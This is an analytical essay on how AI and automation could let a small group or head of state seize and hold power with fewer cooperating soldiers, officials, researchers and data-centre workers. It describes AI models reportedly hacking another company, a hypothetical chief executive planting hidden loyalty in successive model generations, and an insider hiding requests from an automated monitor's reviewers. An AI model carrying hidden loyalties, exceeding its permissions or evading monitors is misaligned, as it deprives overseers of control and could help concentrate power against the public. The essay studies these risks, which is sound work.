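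The same formula can allow for this. If the officer's loyalty is worth 8 points instead of 2, he joins only when *p* is above 0.9, and if it is worth 10 or more, nothing the plotters announce will move him. Plotters therefore have to create more confidence among more loyal soldiers, and in some armies no broadcast could create enough. Davidson says American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so they would probably have a high threshold and strong doubts about any coup.

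If ten soldiers could already stage a coup without machines, armed robots may add little in countries where coups are common. Where no battalion would take part, a few hundred of them could supply the force a coup needs at the start. But the rest of the army would still have to stand aside, and officers who expected each other to resist would have little reason to stand aside just because the attackers were robots.

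Davidson says a coup could also rely on machines to stand by. If 10 per cent of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, he argues, the 10 per cent would win. The plotter would not need a broadcast to change the idle machines' expectations, because they have none. A colonel who storms a radio station can bluff a human garrison into joining him, but a robot garrison will obey whoever holds its access codes. This gives a plotter inside the chain of command, such as a president, an advantage over the colonel. Where only part of the army is automated, however, a plotter still has to persuade the human part to stay in barracks.

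Singh's account also suggests how a coup by a partly automated force might fail. In 2016, coup plotters in Turkey captured a television station and broadcast their victory, as he would have advised. But they had not captured President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach takes this as evidence that nobody can now silence every rival channel. AI could produce a convincing video of a president resigning, but it would also make soldiers slower to believe any video, including the plotters' own.

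### How many people it takes to hold a country

To stay in power against a population that actively resists, a ruler needs people on the streets, at power stations and in thousands of towns, because soldiers who take a palace control only a few buildings. Military planners measure the force needed by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people |
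|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing | A little over 2 |
| East Germany's secret police, 1989 | About 5.5 |
| Foreign troops in Iraq, 2003–04 | About 6 |
| NATO force in Bosnia, 1996 | Roughly 18 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland during the Troubles | About 20 |
| US Army guideline for fighting an insurgency, 2006 | 20 to 25 |

The figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants became well known through James Quinlivan's article "Force Requirements in Stability Operations" (1995), which used Northern Ireland as one of its main examples. In the United States, with 340 million people, that ratio would mean 6.8 million soldiers and police. The country has fewer than 3 million, even counting reservists. If only 100,000 of them were willing to serve a ruler who had seized power, each would have to do the work of 68 people.

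Automation would cut this number by an amount that depends on which tasks it leaves to people. If half of the 20 spend their time watching, checking papers and writing reports, and machines take over all of that, the ruler still needs 10 per 1,000, or 3.4 million people in the United States. Much of the work of East Germany's secret police was similar, with officers opening letters, listening to telephone calls and reading reports from roughly 170,000 or more informers. Software could do most of this, but people would still have to break up crowds, search flats and take people to cells.

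The ratios are only rough guides, and they make a ruler's position look weaker than it is. Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns in a 2011 article in *Security Studies* and found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 people. The ratios also come from places where armed groups were fighting the government. Most people under most dictatorships obey, so the security forces only have to deal with those who don't. A ruler may also not need to control the whole country. Myanmar's generals, with perhaps three to seven soldiers per 1,000 people, kept the largest cities after 2021 while losing much of the countryside.

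The number of soldiers a ruler needs depends on how many other people cooperate. Ten are enough when everyone else goes along, but 6.8 million might be too few if nobody did. A partly automated force would help a ruler most when cooperation is partial, by frightening people who might otherwise join a protest. If the protest grew anyway, the ruler would soon run short of people to make arrests.

### Who can still refuse

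When one person can run several machines, a ruler has fewer people to persuade. Suppose an army has 500 trained drone pilots and a president wants 100 drones over the capital. If each pilot flies one drone, he needs 100 willing pilots, or one in five. If each can fly five, he needs 20, or one in 25. If 90 per cent of the pilots refused, the remaining 50 would be too few in the first case but enough in the second. But if he has no spare pilots, each one who walks out grounds five drones instead of one.

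Distance probably makes obedience easier too. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65 per cent of volunteers went on to the highest voltage. When they had to press his hand onto the shock plate, only 30 per cent did. Critics doubt how well a laboratory represents a war, and drone pilots, though miles away, may see a target's face on a screen. Still, soldiers who refused to fire at people in front of them, as officers did outside the Russian parliament in 1991, might have acted differently if they had been operating weapons from an office.

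Ukraine already keeps the kind of records that would expose shirking. The country's battle-management software, according to the Kyiv Independent, logs every successful ground-robot mission, and units earn points that they spend on equipment.

Good drone operators are hard to replace. Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. Basic training takes only three to four weeks, according to RUSI, so a ruler could quickly find new pilots, but not skilled ones. Russian commanders seem to see Ukrainian pilots as important targets, since Watling found that their forces systematically search for pilots to kill them.

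The argument is weakest for domestic crackdowns, where this skill might matter less. Ukrainian pilots need it because the enemy jams their signals and shoots at them. A government that controlled the phone network and faced unarmed protesters might manage with beginners. It would need experts if the opposition obtained jammers or drones of its own, or if part of the army resisted.

The people who keep drones working might have more power to refuse than those who fly them. According to Molloy, Ukrainian drones used two main radio bands in 2023, and by 2025 their signals ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz as each side tried to escape the other's jamming. Someone had to redesign the radios for each change. When no enemy is jamming the signals, redesigns can wait, but batteries and motors still fail, and a technician can refuse to replace them without confronting anyone.

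Ukraine has already faced refusal on a very large scale. In January 2026 its defence minister said that around 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and some 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. Livingstone cites these figures alongside the army's move from infantry to machines. An elected government defending its country is very different from a usurper, but the effect on leverage is similar, because drones helped the front hold without hundreds of thousands of people who withheld their service. The front still had gaps that Russian infiltrators could use, so the missing soldiers mattered, though much less than they would have in 2022.

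A state may also separate its drone crews from everyone else. Molloy reports that Ukraine has created a branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, with its own military occupations. Ukraine had good military reasons for this, but in a dictatorship such a branch could become the kind of specialised force that was less likely to defect in Dworschak's data on uprisings.

### Technical limits and rules a ruler could drop

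Some of the people in the table are there because machines can't do their work, and others because a rule or a commander requires them. The difference matters to anyone who relies on these people to refuse orders, because a ruler can quickly drop the requirement but can't replace the first group until machines can do their work.

Both technical limits and policy keep humans involved in the decision to kill. Mykola Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the robot assault in 2025, insists that a human must always make the final decision, but his reasons are practical. He asks how anyone could be sure that an AI would tell a friend from an enemy and not malfunction (quoted in Kottasová and colleagues). If the software improved, his objection would weaken. American military policy, which the section on laws and contracts covers, also requires human judgment over the use of force. But weapons that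 need no approval for each strike have existed for decades where the target is easy to recognise. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals and dives at their source.

Recognising people is much harder, but how hard depends on what a ruler wants. Software that has to pick out an armed man among commuters will make more mistakes than a lawful army would tolerate, whereas enforcing a curfew by attacking anyone outdoors only requires software to detect a person. The technical limit can therefore depend partly on the standard of care, and a ruler who ignored that standard would stop depending on human judgment sooner than a democratic army would.

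Today's machines could not do physical tasks such as searching a house, moving a prisoner to another cell or replacing a burnt-out motor, even if the rules were loosened. Even the robot that held its position for 45 days went back every 48 hours for maintenance and reloading, which gave its crew about 22 opportunities to withhold ammunition.

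## Engineers and officials

Software will probably take over desk work before manual work, so a would-be ruler could stop depending on engineers and officials fairly early. Today he needs researchers to train AI models and correct their faults, and security staff to control who uses the models and monitor their requests. He also needs officials to turn his orders into payments, permits, criminal charges and prison places.

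Engineers and officials usually resist individually, by refusing a request, resigning, leaking or delaying. They seldom walk out together as Northern Ireland's power-station workers did. The table gives an American example of each individual act.

| Form | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | In 1972 the White House gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of almost 500 supporters of President Nixon's opponent to investigate. He locked it in a safe. | The investigations never happened |
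| Resigning | In 1973 the two most senior officials in the Justice Department left rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. | The next in line dismissed him that evening, but the outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency |
| Leaking | In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists proof that a spy agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. | Congress ended the programme in 2015 |
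| Delaying | In 2017 Gary Cohn, an adviser, took a letter ending a trade agreement with South Korea off President Trump's desk, according to the journalist Bob Woodward. | The agreement survived |

The letter that Gary Cohn reportedly took from Trump's desk was lawful, but the same tactic would have worked just as well on an unlawful one. Elected leaders can fairly complain when staff obstruct them like this, which gives a would-be ruler a respectable reason to replace officials with software.

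In all four cases, a person saw the order. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could replace the officials who might oppose a head of state, and that AI systems may have no good way to blow the whistle. An agency that sent its orders straight to software could lose this human check without dismissing anyone.

### How much of AI research AI now does

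In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. It rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, none of it reached AL5, at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

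In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's definition specifies the length of a task, while Anthropic's specifies the amount of supervision, so these claims don't show which company is ahead.

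Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, built its index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several measures, including the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part spent on computers instead of people. A rising share would suggest that a company was relying less on its staff, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

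METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, which mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

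The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is weak evidence of how many people the company could do without. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

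In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested autonomy by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models that it has not released. Still, the results fit a distinction between repeating research and originating it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems can now reliably rerun the analysis behind a published paper when they have its code and data. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

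For now, human attention is the scarce resource. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become a constraint because Claude writes so much code. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the project would go only ten times faster. So a walkout would still stop most of the work, although a few loyal employees could keep answering the most important agents.

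Staff numbers are a poor guide to this dependence. Anthropic tripled its staff in a year and hired more technical staff in absolute terms, but juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In Anthropic's study of 58 business customers, only two had cut jobs because of AI, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people, according to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. If a government reduced its staff in the same way, there might be no mass dismissal to protest against, and it would have fewer staff who could refuse its orders.

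### Letters, resignations and the Pentagon

Employees of AI companies have shown that they can influence their employers' decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The company reinstated him within five days. The signers had leverage because a rival had offered to hire them, but they used it to support the chief executive against the directors whose job was to check him, and researchers might also support a popular founder in a power grab.

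In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter whose title became a slogan for slowing AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Days later Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman also urged a slower pace. President Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules.

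It is hard to say how much of this change came from the employees. Executives had their own reason for caution, because OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. A signed letter also does an employer no harm unless the signers are prepared to stop work. Still, the episode shows that staff can speak openly and that some executives will partly agree. A ruler who controlled the courts and police could make speaking out much more dangerous.

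Refusal at one company can also move the work elsewhere. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but other companies carried on with Maven.

The clearest refusal by a developer came in February 2026, when Anthropic would not drop two exclusions on the US Defense Department's use of Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems.

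Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Altman said the agreement kept similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in March. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

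The six-month allowance suggests that the military could not replace Claude immediately, though a rival was ready the same day. Anthropic's refusal hurt both sides and started a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it could not by itself keep the government from getting a capable model. A government would be in a weaker position if it had only one capable supplier, or if employees at all its suppliers objected to the same thing, since researchers could then refuse wherever they worked.

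### How an order passes through a civil service

Suppose a president orders the tax service to freeze the bank accounts of his opponents' donors. A lawyer has to find legal grounds, a team has to extract the names from a database, and an authorized official has to sign. Other staff have to deal with the banks and thousands of complaints. Any of them can ask for the order in writing, send it to another department for an opinion, or follow every procedure to the letter. These steps can delay the order for weeks, during which journalists may find out and a judge may rule.

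The law gives some officials a personal reason to be careful. In the American government, an official who certifies an illegal payment may have to repay it. But a ruler can remove a careful official. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to the system that makes most federal payments. The department put him on leave, and he retired. The team soon had access, but a judge restricted it about a week later.

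AI could do much of the work in the tax example, such as drafting the legal argument, finding the names and answering the complaints, but it could not supply a valid signature. Officials who refuse to sign usually have reasons other than the difficulty of the paperwork. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. At least seven prosecutors in New York and Washington resigned rather than do it. The request to the court was only a few pages long and took little labour, but the department had to find a lawyer willing to sign it, and eventually did.

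A ruler who needs an official's signature can ask eligible officials one at a time until one agrees. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, he will have to ask five on average, and the chance that ten in a row refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. He can't replace thousands of local officials this way in a week. Automation would therefore remove his need for the many people who carry out an order, who are the hardest to replace quickly, and leave him needing a few signatures that he can probably get.

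A signature matters only if someone outside the ruler's control checks it. The judge in the Adams case had to approve the department's request to drop the charges, and he barred it from bringing them again so that it could not hold them over the mayor. In 1920 the German central bank refused to pay out money on Kapp's signature. If the court or the bank had automatically accepted whatever it received, the officials' refusals would have achieved less.

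A ruler who wanted to replace a whole civil service with AI would have to do more than dismiss it. In February 2025 the American government dismissed more than 300 employees of the agency that looks after its nuclear weapons. Within days it withdrew nearly all the dismissals, and it struggled to contact people whose work email it had cut off. The ruler would have to know which officials did essential work. He would also need their records in digital form, permission to use each system, and models that could handle exceptions nobody had written down.

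*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for surveillance or policing, from American licence-plate readers to the Chinese platform that produced the lists of suspects in Xinjiang. It found that combining administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment helped governments act in authoritarian ways. Keeping systems separate did not reliably prevent this, because it left nobody clearly responsible.

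They also found that human oversight had little effect when users didn't follow the rules meant to ensure it. Officials may therefore keep their posts, and their formal power to object, while approving whatever the software produces. A ruler would then still depend on people to press a button, but those people would have less time and information to notice an unlawful order than the officials who once prepared such orders by hand.

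### How few insiders could be enough

If AI can do both research and paperwork, a few dozen people who control it might be able to seize power. Anthropic has described a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder. In an example of Hadshar's, a single chief executive starts the process by telling the company's AI to build hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation passes that loyalty on to the next. Governments buy the models for their armies and offices, and years later he calls on the models' loyalty.

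The strongest reason to think more people would be necessary is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have never written down. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who had made the material had left. When engineers followed the old process, the product didn't work properly. Their cleaner ingredients lacked an essential impurity, and the original makers had never known that it mattered.

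AI researchers probably leave less of their work unrecorded than weapons makers did, because they type most of their decisions into code, messages and instructions to agents. Anthropic could estimate how much of its research Claude led by examining such records, and the same records could help to train a model to replace the researchers. The knowledge that remains tacit is mainly judgement about which experiments are worth running, and the agents in Kirgis's study seem to have fallen short on the same judgement.

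The need for legal authority is a stronger safeguard against a company than against a head of state. A chief executive who controls the best AI models still has no power to command a regiment or sign a warrant, and would have to deceive or win over the people who do. A president has that authority but not the technical skills, and can hire or compel people who have them. An alliance between the two would need help from fewer other people than either would alone.

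Based on evidence from late 2026, a few dozen insiders probably could not keep improving a leading AI company's models, because AI agents still need too much direction and make poor choices in open-ended research. But a seizure of power may need only the models that already exist, and the ruler would keep those even if the researchers who trained them left. He would, however, fall behind his rivals. While research still needs people, he would lose more from their departure if AI were progressing faster. At twice the old pace, a six-month stoppage loses what used to be a year's progress.

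Security staff may matter more than researchers on the day of a coup, because they can revoke a password or notice that someone is misusing a model. But there are few of them, and software already does most of their monitoring. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and that month blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Whoever sets the rules for choosing those 50 could hide his own requests from the reviewers without needing their cooperation.

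In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies could use their strongest systems internally to accumulate power without outsiders detecting it. They recommend limiting each system to the people who need it, and creating a team and a separate board to oversee internal use. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do. These measures would deliberately restore some dependence on humans, since an insider would need people outside his own circle to stay silent. They would protect less against a president, who could appoint the head of the agency that received the information.

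## Data-centre staff and energy workers

The AI systems that could replace researchers and officials run in data centres, which need constant electricity and people to maintain them. A large site holds 100,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. A ruler who relied on AI would depend on the people who keep those chips working and the people who supply their power. Both groups are small, and machines already do much of their work.

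### An ordinary month at a large site

Something fails at such a site several times an hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training runs at that scale have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 2,400 a month. Data from smaller systems suggest similar rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, that would mean one every 23 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, although 17 failures is a small sample. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of an earlier model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, which would scale to one every half hour.

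Most of these failures can wait until a technician is free to make the repair, because Meta's software finds the faulty server, removes it from the job and can bring in a standby. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test the software, it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases.

| Part of the site | Ordinary events | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
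| Servers | Faults in chips, memory and storage | Finds the fault, switches to a spare | Replace parts, send units back to the maker |
| Network | Dirty or broken cables, failed switches | Sends traffic another way | Clean or replace cables |
| Cooling | Worn pumps, clogged filters | Adjusts flow and temperature | Replace, clean and test equipment |
| Power | Voltage dips, ageing batteries | Switches between sources | Service switches, test and refuel generators |
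| Security | Deliveries, visitors, false alarms | Records, locks doors, raises alarms | Check people, respond to alarms |

On a Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs, 78 per cent of interruptions came from hardware, most often from the memory attached to the GPUs. Cooling caused only 0.3 per cent, partly because technicians were looking after the cooling plant, so that figure is a poor guide to what would happen if they stayed at home for a month. Each network link rarely fails, but a large site has many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches fail each month. At that rate, a site with 100,000 such links would lose about 57 a month.

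Some faults still need an expert to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions in which a server had corrupted the calculation, often without any obvious breakdown. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

Many repairs also depend on people from outside the site. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and many cases needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). *SIGMA* (2025) found that the schedule of outside service engineers was the main limit on repair time in a cluster of newly introduced AI chips. The chip maker's technicians may therefore matter as much as the operator's own.

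AI does more of the diagnosis than of the repair. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines across Google's data centres. The system reduced downtime by 18.3 per cent on GPU machines and 16.1 per cent on those with Google's own chips. Robots have narrower jobs, such as patrolling with cameras, fetching storage tapes and moving heavy equipment. Technicians still do the work inside servers, where cables are packed tightly and each model has a different layout. In DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centres, said the company was interested in robots mainly because some new servers would be very heavy, and added that "we need people".

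Operators also choose to limit what AI may do. In the *Global Data Center Survey 2025* by the Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for the industry, most operators would let AI analyse sensor readings and predict maintenance, but not control equipment or change its settings. A ruler short of trusted staff could lift that limit in a day.

### Few people, and many builders

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Operators told JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, that a typical building of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave, so 50 workers could keep about ten on duty at any moment.

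Nobody publishes a standard figure for staff per megawatt, but it can be roughly estimated. Virginia's roughly 340 data-centre buildings need 5 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. That is about 15 megawatts each, so 50 workers per building would mean three to four per megawatt. The true ratio is probably lower, since the average building may be smaller than the typical one that the operators described.

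Developers plan far fewer jobs per megawatt at new AI sites. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI, is planning a Texas computing campus with about 4.3 GW of its own generating capacity and more than 500 permanent jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW*. That is about one job for every 8 or 9 MW, or a thirtieth of the Virginia ratio. Companies' job promises can be too high or too low, and they often leave out contractors. For SpaceX's data centres in Southaven, Mississippi, the governor's office announcement *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) promised "hundreds of permanent jobs", while Harress's *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026) gives 100 for six data centres. But sites clearly need fewer people per unit of computing as they grow, because one technician can look after a rack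 that uses 120 kilowatts about as easily as one that uses ten.

Construction can employ up to 1,500 workers at a site, according to JLARC, which is 30 for each permanent worker in a typical building. George Mason University (2026) puts the construction of one building at 12 to 18 months, after which the crews move on. Companies depend on them only for that period, unless they keep expanding the site. Local people also have a say at this stage. In November 2026 American voters rejected data-centre projects in many places, Harress reports, while the work at Southaven went ahead.

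### How long a site would run by itself

In the spring of 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick began testing a data centre with no staff on site. It lowered a sealed steel tube to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet down, and left it there for two years. The tube held 864 servers, by Microsoft's count, in dry nitrogen, and cold seawater carried away the heat. The islands' grid supplied the electricity, and engineers monitored the servers from land.

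DCD reports slightly different numbers, with six of 855 sealed servers failing in just over 25 months, against eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre on land. That is 0.7 per cent against 5.9 per cent, which matches Microsoft's claim of one-eighth the failure rate. There were only 14 failures in all, so even allowing only for chance, the true failure rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 times the sealed rate. The team's best guesses at the cause were the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of people to bump into things.

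Natick's designers planned to replace every server about once in five years and to switch off any that failed sooner. Even at the failure rate on land, 5.9 per cent in 25 months, about 86 per cent of servers would still be working after five years. So an ordinary data centre could lose its server technicians and keep most of its computing power for years, provided its cooling and power supply kept working.

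AI hardware is harder to cool than the servers in the Natick tube. The tube used about 240 kilowatts and, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*, had 12 racks, or about 20 kilowatts per rack. A rack of current AI chips can use 120 kilowatts or more. Air can't carry away that much heat, so pumps push liquid through plates fixed to the chips. If the flow stops, the chips have to slow down or switch off very quickly. Liquid cooling removes many fans, which also wear out, but adds pumps, filters, seals and a fluid that someone has to keep clean.

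AI chips also fail much more often than Natick's servers did. If nobody repairs anything and IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month holds, the stock model from the section on continuous help gives the share of machines still working.

| Monthly failure rate | Still working after one year | Time until 40% remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | Just under 4 years |
| 5% | 54% | About 18 months |

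Teams elsewhere report comparable rates. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs where engineers cut daily failures from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Without repairs, the cluster would have lost almost half its machines in the first month at the early rate, but only about 3 per cent a month at the later one. A ruler who dismissed the staff of a new site would therefore do much worse than one who waited until they had removed the early faults.

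These estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because many machines that fail work again after a restart, though some later fail again. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months, and warns that such machines are unlikely to recover on their own.

The effect of chip failures also depends on what the site is used for. Training a very large model usually requires every chip to work in step, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at 100,000 GPUs, recovering from each stop takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time would go to training. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups, so that one group could restart while the others carried on. The work of running a finished model is even easier to divide, because each copy needs only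 a small part of the site. A ruler who needed AI to read intercepted messages or direct police drones could therefore go on using his existing model while chips failed one by one, though training its successor would suffer much sooner.

Cooling and power would probably fail before the chips did. In an invented example, a cooling system needs ten pumps and has twelve, and each pump has a 2 per cent chance of failing each month. If nobody repairs them, the chance that more than two have failed is about 3 per cent after three months and about 50 per cent after a year. If the ruler can manage with six pumps and half the chips, the chance of having too few pumps within the year is under 1 per cent. The example shows why operators install spare equipment and why a partly used site can last much longer than a full one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates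 that large AI systems need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than they use, to cover failures.

A large AI site with no staff might plausibly run for weeks or months before a fault that needed physical repair shut down much of it. With five or ten loyal technicians, a supply of spares and permission to run at half capacity, it might last for years. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has left a modern liquid-cooled site unattended for that long. SpaceX may provide a test. In November 2026 American regulators conditionally approved its plan for up to a million orbiting data-centre satellites, IBTimes UK reports. Nobody could visit the satellites to change a part, so the company would depend on launching replacements. The first satellite does not have to be working until 2033.

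### Who keeps the electricity flowing

A data centre can wait a week for a new memory chip, but in a power cut its batteries last only minutes before diesel generators have to take over. According to Harress, each generator at one planned site in Mississippi could empty its tank in about 27 hours, so the site would depend on fuel deliveries in any longer outage.

The number of people behind the electricity varies greatly with the type of plant. These figures are rough and typical of rich countries.

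| Plant of about 1 GW | Permanent staff | Fuel supply | If the staff stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, modern type | 30 to 60 | Continuous, by pipeline | Hours or days, longer with remote control |
| Nuclear | 500 to 1,000 | New fuel every 18 to 24 months | Operators have to shut it down first |
| Solar | 20 to 100, mostly travelling crews | None | Output falls slowly over months |
| Batteries | A handful, often none on site | Charged from other plants | Empty within hours unless recharged |

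Solar panels come closest to a power source that a ruler could build once and leave unattended, but they produce nothing at night, and a large data centre would need an enormous area of panels and many batteries. A nuclear plant can run for a year and a half without new fuel but needs far more staff than other power sources. Its employees can't simply walk out, because an unattended reactor is dangerous, but they can refuse to cooperate by shutting it down in an orderly way.

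Plants on a public grid also depend on control rooms, where a small number of operators balance supply and demand second by second. In the spring of 2020, several dozen of New York's grid operators and support staff lived at their control centres for weeks to avoid catching Covid. The episode shows how few people the state's grid relied on and how easily an employer could house and guard them. The United States has far more line workers, about 120,000, and a full apprenticeship takes around four years. But a grid can run without most of them until a storm brings lines down, and utilities regularly borrow crews from one another.

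In July 2012 Con Edison, which supplies New York City, locked out more than 8,000 workers, most of its workforce, in a contract dispute. About 5,000 managers ran the system through a heatwave, putting off much of the maintenance, and there was no general blackout. The lockout ended after almost four weeks, as severe thunderstorms approached. The managers could keep a working system going, but nobody wanted to rely on them to rebuild a damaged one. The Ulster power workers had much more leverage than Con Edison's workers because nobody else could run their stations.

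### A site with its own power station

When Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centre on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, opened in January 2026, it ran on its own gas turbines, with diesel generators in reserve. It joined the public grid only at the end of November, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility with about 10 million customers, runs that grid. Musk said the link would bring "almost a gigawatt". Skidmore (2026) notes in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that TVA had not confirmed that figure.

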